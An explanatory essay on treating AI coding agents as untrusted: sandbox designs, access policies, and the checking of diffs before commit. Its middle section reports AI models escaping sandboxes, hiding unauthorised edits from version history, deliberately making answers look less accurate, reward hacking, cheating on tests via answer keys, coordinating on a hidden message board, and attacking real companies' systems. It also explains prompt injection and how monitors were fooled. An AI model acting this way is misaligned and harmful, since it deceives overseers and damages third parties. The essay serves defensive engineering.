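# Sandboxing AI coding agents as untrusted programs, and checking their reported changes before commit

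## What it means to treat a coding agent as hostile

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. Many coding agents work on a programmer's computer under the programmer's account, so by default they can do whatever the programmer can do there. A sandbox restricts this access by enforcing limits on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Phones and web browsers have long run apps and web pages from strangers in sandboxes, and the makers of coding agents have more recently adopted the idea. Stricter designs also hold back the agent's changes until they pass a check outside the sandbox. An engineer can design both the sandbox and the check on the assumption that the model may act against the person who runs the agent.

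### One task, from request to commit

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, using a small example. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox (which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access), the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with text, either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the model first requests the contents of the README. The harness runs the command, appends the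 output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture", and control returns to the user.

The model only emits text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file, so engineers can add a check before an action runs. But whatever a tool returns goes into the same stream of text as the user's request. If a README contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to train models to resist it.

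The agent's edits go into the workspace, the folder where it is allowed to write, which is usually a copy of a code repository. Version-control software such as Git can then compare the edited copy with the original and produce a diff, a line-by-line list of the differences. A commit records the change in the repository, where colleagues and automated build systems will pick it up. Bolin says that the agent's primary output is often the code, and that a separate closing message marks the end of the turn. The model writes that message, while the diff is computed from the files, and nothing in the agent's loop ensures that the message matches the diff.

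The trusted side consists of the programs and people outside the sandbox that hold credentials and decide what to accept, including whoever makes the commit. In the README example, it may be one programmer who glances at the diff. It is much larger in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents unattended on GitHub's servers. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists as trusted the machine's hardware and operating-system kernel, the container software, a network firewall, a proxy for traffic to the model and a gateway that starts the tool servers. The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions and saves its diff as a file. After checks have passed, a separate job with write permission turns that file into a proposed change.

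The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends running it outside, so that credentials never enter the environment where model-written code executes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the same separation in a hosted service, where a log of every model call and tool call connects the two parts. GitHub runs the harness inside the container, so it keeps the model credentials in the proxy outside.

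### The assumption

A design treats a model as untrusted when its security does not depend on the model's actions being benign or its statements being true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes no assumption about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation, and adds that this "neither assumes nor excludes pre-existing misalignment". It compares this approach to that of an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle any request from a hostile process. Kernel engineers do not think most programs are hostile, but they design for hostile ones because they cannot reliably tell which programs those are. The paper accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the other defences, and argues only that security should not rest on good behaviour alone.

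In its March 2026 threat model, published in *Under the hood*, GitHub writes, "we assume an agent will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". It also assumes that the agent will communicate over unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. These are design assumptions rather than forecasts, and the engineers derive four rules from them: layer the defences, give agents no secrets, stage and vet every write, and log everything. The product's documentation gives a more practical version of the assumption, an adversary who can make a compromised component behave arbitrarily within its privileges. An engineer can list those privileges and ask what the worst use of each would be, without any theory of the model's psychology.

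The rule therefore does not depend on a model's motives, and people who suspect models of scheming could build the same sandbox as people who think models are harmless but clumsy. VirtusLab, a software company that surveyed sandboxing tools for coding agents, cites developers whose agents wiped home folders or found cloud credentials and started running up bills. It observes that a vague instruction and broad permissions are enough to cause this, even without a malicious model. The code editor Zed sandboxes its agents by default on the even weaker assumption that an agent cannot be trusted to judge whether the user would want a given action.

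### Three sources of harm and one boundary

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into three categories by source. User misuse includes malice, but also asking the agent to get round an annoying check or running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for; one of Anthropic's examples is a model that left a sandbox to finish its task. External attackers use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model. Anthropic does not expect model misbehaviour to fade as models improve. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

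A real case can fit more than one category. In an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt with instructions to send credentials to an outside address. The researcher, playing the attacker, wrote the prompt, the employee entered it in good faith, and Claude followed it. The defences in and around the model did not stop this because they assumed that whatever the user types reflects what the user intends. Anthropic concludes that only limits on readable files and on egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) would have prevented the leak.

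Those limits work against all three sources because they don't depend on why the agent misbehaves. A credential that is not in the sandbox can't be taken from it. A rule that refuses connections to unlisted addresses blocks the same connections whether the cause is a careless user, an injected instruction or a model pursuing some aim of its own.

Defences inside the model, by contrast, change how often a bad action occurs. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, single attempts succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. I think the second number is the relevant one for security.

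An attacker can keep trying until something works. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model acting as the gatekeeper correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers will look for the 1% it allows.

These protections depend on a sound boundary, and the model itself is a possible attacker of that boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses the objection that capable models will break out, and discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions through a shared package service. The paper attributes the incident to an unguarded path and defends the principle of containment. That reading is fair but only partly reassuring, because the paper also concedes that such boundaries are difficult to build when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

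Reviewing a finished change is less reliable than enforcing a boundary, because how well review works depends heavily on why the agent went wrong. If the model made an honest mistake, its closing message usually gives a fair account of what it was attempting, and a failing test may expose the fault. An injected instruction tends to produce something foreign to the task, so comparing the change with the request can reveal it. A deceptive model would write the change, the explanation and perhaps the tests, and could fit them all to what a reviewer expects, so the reviewer could no longer treat the explanation as evidence. Adding a second model as reviewer helps less if it is a copy of the first. GitHub's automated threat check uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, with different instructions and no write permission. This protects reasonably well against one run going wrong, but less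 well against a fault that every copy shares.

### What the agent can reach, and whether to accept its work

The problem of confining an untrusted program is older than language models. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, and describes the task of constraining that program so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that engineers still cite. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults means refusing any access that has not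 been permitted, as an allowlist does. Complete mediation is easy to miss in practice. For example, the Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the command-running tool that Codex supplies, so tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

Lampson also noticed that a program can still harm the customer when unauthorised access is blocked, either by leaking the data it was given or by failing to perform as advertised. He saw some hope of technical safeguards against leaks, which otherwise leave no trace. Failure to perform as advertised seemed to have no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, although the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence.

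The design of coding agents divides the same way, into what the agent can reach and whether the trusted side can accept its work and its account of that work. Lampson's consolation that bad work at least leaves the customer with evidence is less reassuring for code than it sounds. The customer has the diff, but a subtle flaw in a long diff may go unnoticed until well after the commit.

Writers on sandboxing mostly address only how to contain the agent, and often say so. VirtusLab leaves bugs and vulnerabilities in generated code out of scope, arguing that human programmers produce them too and that review and testing already exist to catch them. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance makes the user responsible for inaccurate or manipulated output. This division of labour is sensible for someone building a sandbox, but a design that treats the model as untrusted must also address the agent's output.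 It can't rely on ordinary code review alone for this, because ordinary review presumes that the author of a diff is acting in good faith.

Containment and review support each other. If the sandbox holds, the reviewer knows that the agent can affect only a known set of outputs, so they can concentrate on checking those. GitHub's documentation says that staging limits a compromised component to affecting the stage in which it runs and whatever it passes to the next stage. The sandbox contains the effects within the stage, leaving the reviewer to check what is passed on.

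### What the assumption costs

Treating a coding agent as hostile can make it less useful. Lampson accepted from the start that some programs that work when unconfined will not work under confinement. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report from the code editor Cursor that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic build and test steps, and that a naive sandbox blocks them. GitHub found that many coding agents break without full access to the host machine, and calls keeping all secrets away from agents a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. At the strict end, Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product inside a temporary container on the company's own servers. Claude has no lasting workspace there and no access to the user's files, which greatly limits both what can go wrong and what Claude can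 do.

Christodorescu and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty, which is that least privilege requires someone to know what the program's job is. A phone app's developer writes it for a fixed purpose and can declare its permissions in advance, whereas an agent gets its job from a user's prompt, and the next prompt may change it. In their example, an agent told to comment on one numbered issue in a project tracker needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Wiping the agent's memory and restarting it with new permissions would be safe but would lose useful context. Keeping the memory means choosing new permissions when it may already contain text from strangers.

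The usual reply is that without a boundary, a cautious user has to approve the agent's commands one at a time. Betts and colleagues describe how people stop reading these requests as they pile up, especially with several agents running at once. With a firm boundary, the agent can work freely inside it and ask only when it needs to go outside it. At Cursor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic also argues that a tight boundary lets the user relax oversight, and it offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code, its coding agent, can run without approval for individual actions.

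That figure counts interruptions in one company's product. It doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented or how many tasks it made impossible, so it is better evidence against the complaint about convenience than the one about capability. Some of the lost capability can be restored. In Cursor's early tests, agents kept retrying a blocked command without changing anything. Once the harness reported which restriction had blocked the command, and sometimes suggested asking for more permission, the agents recovered far more gracefully and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly.

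## What models have done inside test and work environments

The agents in Cursor's early tests only retried blocked commands, but other models have looked for workarounds. Besides the model that left its sandbox to finish a task, Anthropic has seen Claude models search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key.

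Such actions appear to be rare in everyday use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the troubling actions it found while monitoring Claude models occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is normally one response from the model, and a coding task can take hundreds of them. At that average rate, up to 2% of tasks with 200 responses would include such an action. The figure also leaves out any actions that the monitoring missed. During outside testing, a partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

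### Hidden edits

The most direct evidence of concealment concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too risky for general release in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model escaped a sandbox and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, without being asked.

In rare cases, early versions of the model also hid what they had done. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the version history. Another obtained an exact answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. In a third case, the model acknowledged that a block on its permissions was appropriate but tried to get past it anyway, until another automatic check stopped it.

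Anthropic put the rate of such cover-ups below one in 100,000 interactions. Its researchers also found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation in the model's internal activations during these episodes. They concluded that these versions were aware of the deception, even when their written reasoning didn't make that clear.

The hidden edits matter most for a design that reviews changes before commit, because a reviewer who relied on the version history would have missed them. Comparing the files directly with a copy that the agent could not change would have revealed them.

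### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much larger failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes without internet access. In the main test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The sandboxes had access to an internal package service so that agents could install software, and that service could download packages from the internet.

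OpenAI had assumed that agents would use this service only to get packages. Starting in May, during training, agents also used it to leave messages for one another and, later that month, to reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this at the time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. After the service crashed on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it and accidentally erased the message board. The leaders of that response didn't know the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

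Agents that were stuck on their tasks began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, then into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. There they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Staff discovered the activity after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

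OpenAI traces the incident mainly to reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their environment for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this behavior. The agents' persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

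Most of the agents had already found the correct flag by cheating. They continued because some had read the published version of the test, which also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows some awareness that they were out of bounds. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated over whether it was authorized, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals as a separate cause.

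METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the episode, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the weeks when the agents first learned to communicate and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network.

### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four came from hacking exercises built by one outside firm. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

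| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of production data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that the internet was simulated and continued |
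| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

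Several experiments on Mythos 5 prompted the change. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

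The team also tried reminding the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to keep doing what it has been doing. This is a reason to doubt that a coding agent will still follow a rule at the top of its prompt after hours of work.

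Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

### Rates in deliberately weakened sandboxes

Incidents show what can happen but not how often. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and places something useful just outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test combines 26 weakened sandboxes with various tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a credential or a file, and the prompt never gives the model permission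 to leave the sandbox.

The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios involved them using what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. That stricter measure was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

Faisal also reports a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, which counted how often a model used material from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but the figures exclude cases where a model looked around outside the sandbox and took nothing. The 21% to 32% figures are therefore a better guide to how often models will probe a sandbox for weaknesses.

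Escaping a sandbox is different from cheating on a task. Cheating means getting credit by a route that the person who set the task would reject. A model can cheat using only files it is allowed to read, as Claude did when it found test answers in a repository's history, and no sandbox would prevent that. Escaping means gaining access that the sandbox should deny, which a model might do during otherwise honest work. A low cheating rate is therefore a reason to trust a model's finished work somewhat more, including its claims to have completed a task, but it is little help in deciding how strong the sandbox needs to be. Each behavior can still lead to the other. At OpenAI the agents escaped in order to cheat, and the company thinks rewarded cheating in training may have taught them the habit of probing.

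All these rates are harder to apply to ordinary work when models suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activations during Anthropic's behavioural audit. A judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

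A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make the test understate or overstate the risk. A suspicious model may avoid harmful actions it would otherwise take. But in Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On a real network, they might have held back, or they might have wrongly convinced themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

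Siren and the cybersecurity tests ran without protections that ship with the products, so they may overstate the risk in normal use. Anthropic found that the action checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe.

### Misconfiguration, recklessness or hostility

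Claude reached the internet in the four incidents because of misconfiguration, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But misconfiguration doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, though it had the same access in the others. At OpenAI, agents got through a barrier by finding flaws that its engineers didn't know about.

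To catch misconfiguration, engineers should test every route out of a sandbox before the agent starts and watch the logs while it runs. Anthropic acknowledges that either step could have exposed its problem sooner. Engineers should also avoid telling the model anything unverified about its environment. The false statement that there was no internet gave Claude a ready excuse to treat real companies as if they were fictional.

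Recklessness fits more of the evidence, since in nearly every case the model was pursuing an assigned task, often one it could not complete by permitted means. This suggests giving agents a clear scope and an acceptable way to give up. In Siren, models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when they were told what type of sandbox they were in and given six rules, including one to stop and report when the task needed something missing. Giving them a tool for reporting weaknesses also helped.

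Faisal concludes that clear rules are more effective than any sandbox, but Siren can't support that because every sandbox it tested was deliberately weakened. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran these sandboxes inside a hardened outer one and cautioned that instructions do not replace correct configuration. A reckless model still needs a technical limit for when it ignores the rules.

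The main evidence that models are hostile is Mythos Preview's cover-ups. Some of the Hugging Face agents provide further evidence, because they stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access for the group. But hiding a forbidden shortcut is very different from working against the operator as an end in itself, and there is little evidence that models do that.

A design for a hostile agent would not rely on anything the agent writes about its own conduct, including its reasoning. This is also sensible for a model that is merely reckless. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and egregious recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly asserted that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harming no one.

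## Limiting the files and processes an agent can reach

To hold against a reckless or hostile agent, a limit must act on what the agent's programs do, regardless of what the agent writes about them. Suppose a coding agent is fixing a failing test in a Python repository and uses a tool call to ask the harness to run the test suite. The harness starts a process for that command. That process starts others, which the agent's request didn't name, to run individual tests, and one of them tries to write a file.

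### From the command to the kernel's decision

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox built for short commands like this one. When the harness launches a command through Sandlock, the new process pauses before it loads the test program. Sandlock then attaches a list of folders the process may read or write and a filter on the requests it may make. The program starts with these limits in place and cannot remove them.

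An ordinary program writes to a disk by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a test tries to open a results file for writing, the kernel works out which file the path leads to and checks whether it is in a permitted folder. The kernel opens the file if it is in the workspace, but returns an ordinary permission error if it is in the programmer's home folder.

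Starting another process also takes a system call. The kernel gives the child process its parent's restrictions, so a script launched by a test has the same limits as the original command. Sandlock also counts the processes, and a program that tries to exceed the limit gets an error.

Operating-system rules are needed even if the harness reads each tool call and runs only approved commands, because they apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can inspect a command and its arguments beforehand, but cannot see or control the processes the command starts. In the example, the approved command is "run the tests", and the agent may have written those tests a minute earlier. NVIDIA adds that attackers often reach a restricted tool indirectly, through an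 approved one.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can show a command's arguments to the application that launched it, but they treat this only as a cue to tighten the other limits, because a program may not do what its name suggests. NVIDIA still sees some use for command checks as a second layer in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

Operating-system rules cover only the processes they are attached to. Claude Code's sandbox, like that of Codex, covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run inside its own process, according to the University of Vermont's user guide, and follow a separate set of permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool. Local tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events,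 are also outside the sandbox. To block access to a file, an administrator must therefore add it to both the sandbox rules and the permission rules, or put the entire agent in a container or virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole development environment for this reason.

### What each form of isolation trusts

Engineers have only a few basic ways to confine a program. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they manage memory and context in widely different ways but isolate execution in similar ways.

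The lightest method uses rules built into the operating system. Macs have Seatbelt, and Linux has several mechanisms that engineers often combine. Bubblewrap gives a program a view of the file system that contains only chosen folders, Landlock lets a program give up access to files and network ports without needing administrator rights, and seccomp filters system calls by type. With all of these, the agent's code still calls the host's kernel directly, so a kernel bug that a permitted call can trigger may let the code escape the sandbox. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, also share the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the threats Sandlock defends against, and they recommend a virtual machine for hostile workloads from many customers.

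gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. It is an ordinary program that handles the agent's system calls itself and makes a much narrower set of requests to the real kernel. The boundary then depends on gVisor's own code being correct, as the vendor Pillar Security points out. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but considers it potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

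A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that took over that kernel would still have to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Many products for coding agents use microVMs, which strip down the guest system to start faster and expose less code to attack. The designer must trust both the hypervisor and whatever mechanism shares folders between the host and the guest.

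Measurements only partly support this order of strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran five products on one server and counted the kinds of system call that each product's isolation layer made to the host while Python loaded two data libraries. The three microVM products made 8, 13 and 25 kinds, gVisor made 41, and the container product made 62. In 28 tests for leaks of host information, the microVM products failed 0, 0 and 1, gVisor failed 2, and the container product failed 10.

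But the order changed when the study checked 14 kernel features that attackers had used in past escapes. gVisor left five of them reachable, the three microVMs left seven, 11 and 12, and the container left 11. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and the study didn't attempt any live attacks. Its container result is a poor guide to containers in general, because the one container product it tested runs them in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual system-call filter.

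Patching mattered as much as design. By May 2026, one microVM product had used the same hypervisor version for more than 471 days and missed 12 releases, including fixes for two serious vulnerabilities, while the container product was up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking, which seems right because anyone choosing a sandbox has to consider both how strong its boundary is and whether anyone maintains it.

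Buyers can now choose between different types of sandbox. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares nono, which relies on operating-system rules, with the microVM products Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox and with a fourth tool, OpenShell. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test of nono, Claude Code's sandbox and two of TNG's own against six kinds of attack. None of the four blocked all six, but TNG judged each of them better than no sandbox.

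### Startup time and compatibility

On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time to run a trivial command, and Docker's total time was roughly 44 times Sandlock's. The startup times below come from Wang and Zheng and from Pillar Security.

| Form | What has to be sound | Typical startup | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Host kernel | 6 to 30 ms on Linux | Commands use the host's own tools, but need access to temporary folders |
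| Container | Host kernel and container software | 90 to 300 ms | Needs an image containing the right tools |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor's code | About 200 ms | Can slow down or break build tools that depend on details of system calls |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and folder sharing | 100 to 150 ms | Needs its own operating system, usually Linux |

These differences matter most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. At 40 commands a minute and 300 milliseconds per container, it would spend 12 seconds of each minute starting containers. With Sandlock, it would spend about a quarter of a second in total. A harness that keeps one sandbox for the whole task starts it only once. NVIDIA notes that the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

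Loading the software that a task needs can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image included three large Python packages and was not yet on the host. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages. Restoring a saved copy of memory with one of these packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But engineers can't always prepare the right copy in advance. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Their system keeps a small set of saved copies that together cover most requests, and it gives each request a separate clone that it destroys afterwards. Every run can then start clean with little delay, which a security engineer would want.

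Wang and Zheng ran Python, the build tool make, Node and the test runner pytest unmodified under Sandlock once they had granted access to the necessary temporary folders. All ten of their checks on Sandlock's limits gave the expected result. These were simple tests of whether each rule worked and included no deliberate attempts to get around it.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents an open-source microVM sandbox for Macs and compares it with four similar products. The comparison tested for 23 features related to difficulties that developers had reported, such as sharing files or reaching a web server inside the sandbox. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the features, and the other three products had 12. Prasakis both built SideKernel and ran the tests, which did not measure speed or resistance to attack. In all five products, programs in the sandbox received no notification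 when someone edited a shared file on the Mac, so a tool that rebuilds software after each edit could miss the change. An agent inside SideKernel also can't test a native Mac application, because the guest system is Linux.

### A policy for one repository task

Every form of isolation requires someone to decide what the agent may reach. Refusing access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, is the safer starting point. Forgetting to allow a folder makes a test fail, so somebody notices, whereas forgetting to block one lets the agent use it, perhaps without anybody noticing.

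For the agent fixing a Python test, a policy might look like this:

| Resource | Rule |
|---|---|
| Readable | The workspace, the Python installation and the system libraries it needs |
| Writable | The source and test folders in the workspace, and one temporary folder |
| Protected | Settings for the agent, the editor, Git and the build system: readable, never writable |
| Network | None; the harness installs the project's dependencies beforehand |
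| Processes and memory | At most 64 processes and 4 GB of memory |
| Time | Ten minutes per command, two hours for the task |
| Everything else | Refused, with a message naming the rule that applied |

The numbers are illustrative. A real policy would take them from an ordinary run of the test suite, with some room to spare.

The policy lets the agent write to only two folders in the workspace. This also prevents it from creating new settings files elsewhere in the workspace, including ones nobody thought to block. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to protect settings wherever they are stored, since trusted tools may run commands that they find in them. It says that only a person editing the file directly should be able to change them, and that the agent's software should not offer users the option to approve such a change.

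Opinions differ more on what the agent may read. Claude Code's sandbox restricts writes to the workspace but, according to Anthropic, allows reads outside it. NVIDIA recommends limiting reads outside the workspace, but treats its limits on writes and network access as mandatory. Sandlock denies access to the rest of the home folder by default. Sandlock's default is better for an untrusted model, because anything the agent can read could end up in its diff, which leaves the sandbox even when the network is blocked.

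Limits on processes and memory also vary in strength. Sandlock enforces its memory limit by adding up the memory that programs request and kills a program that goes over. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code but recommend cgroups, a Linux kernel feature, against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine. A time limit belongs in the harness, outside the sandbox, and must end every process that the command started.

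NVIDIA proposes tiers of access rules because no policy will anticipate everything. An organisation first forbids access to its most sensitive files, which no user can override. The next tiers allow free access to the workspace, apart from settings, and a list of specific exceptions that the work needs. The agent's software refuses any other action unless the user approves it. Each approval should cover only one action, because a remembered approval for something legitimate can let a harmful action through later.

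### Checking where a path leads

A rule that restricts access by folder depends on correctly determining which folder a file is in. Operating systems allow symbolic links, which are small files that redirect any program opening them to another location. Programmers use them routinely, and a repository can contain them.

A symbolic link in the workspace can lead to a file elsewhere on the computer. A check that only compares the text of a path with a list of permitted folders would miss this, and the agent could then read or change the file. Anthropic ran into this issue when designing the shared folders in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The fix is to follow every link before checking whether the final location is permitted.

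Even then, another process could replace a link after the check but before the file is opened, so it is safest for the component that opens the file to do the checking. With Landlock, the kernel applies the rule as part of opening the file, so Sandlock leaves all decisions about paths to Landlock. Where a separate supervisor has to decide, as with some network addresses, it copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the request.

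### Where the agent loop runs, and who can make exceptions

The harness and its agent loop can run inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic has tried several arrangements across three products.

In the chat product, the agent loop and the code both run on Anthropic's servers, with the code inside a gVisor container, so the user has no dangerous commands to approve. Anthropic's main concern there is protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data separate.

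Claude Code's loop runs on the programmer's machine, outside the sandbox, and determines for each command whether the sandbox applies, so it can make exceptions. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead the loop to run a command without the sandbox. Anthropic accepts some reliance on users because most of them are programmers who can read a shell command.

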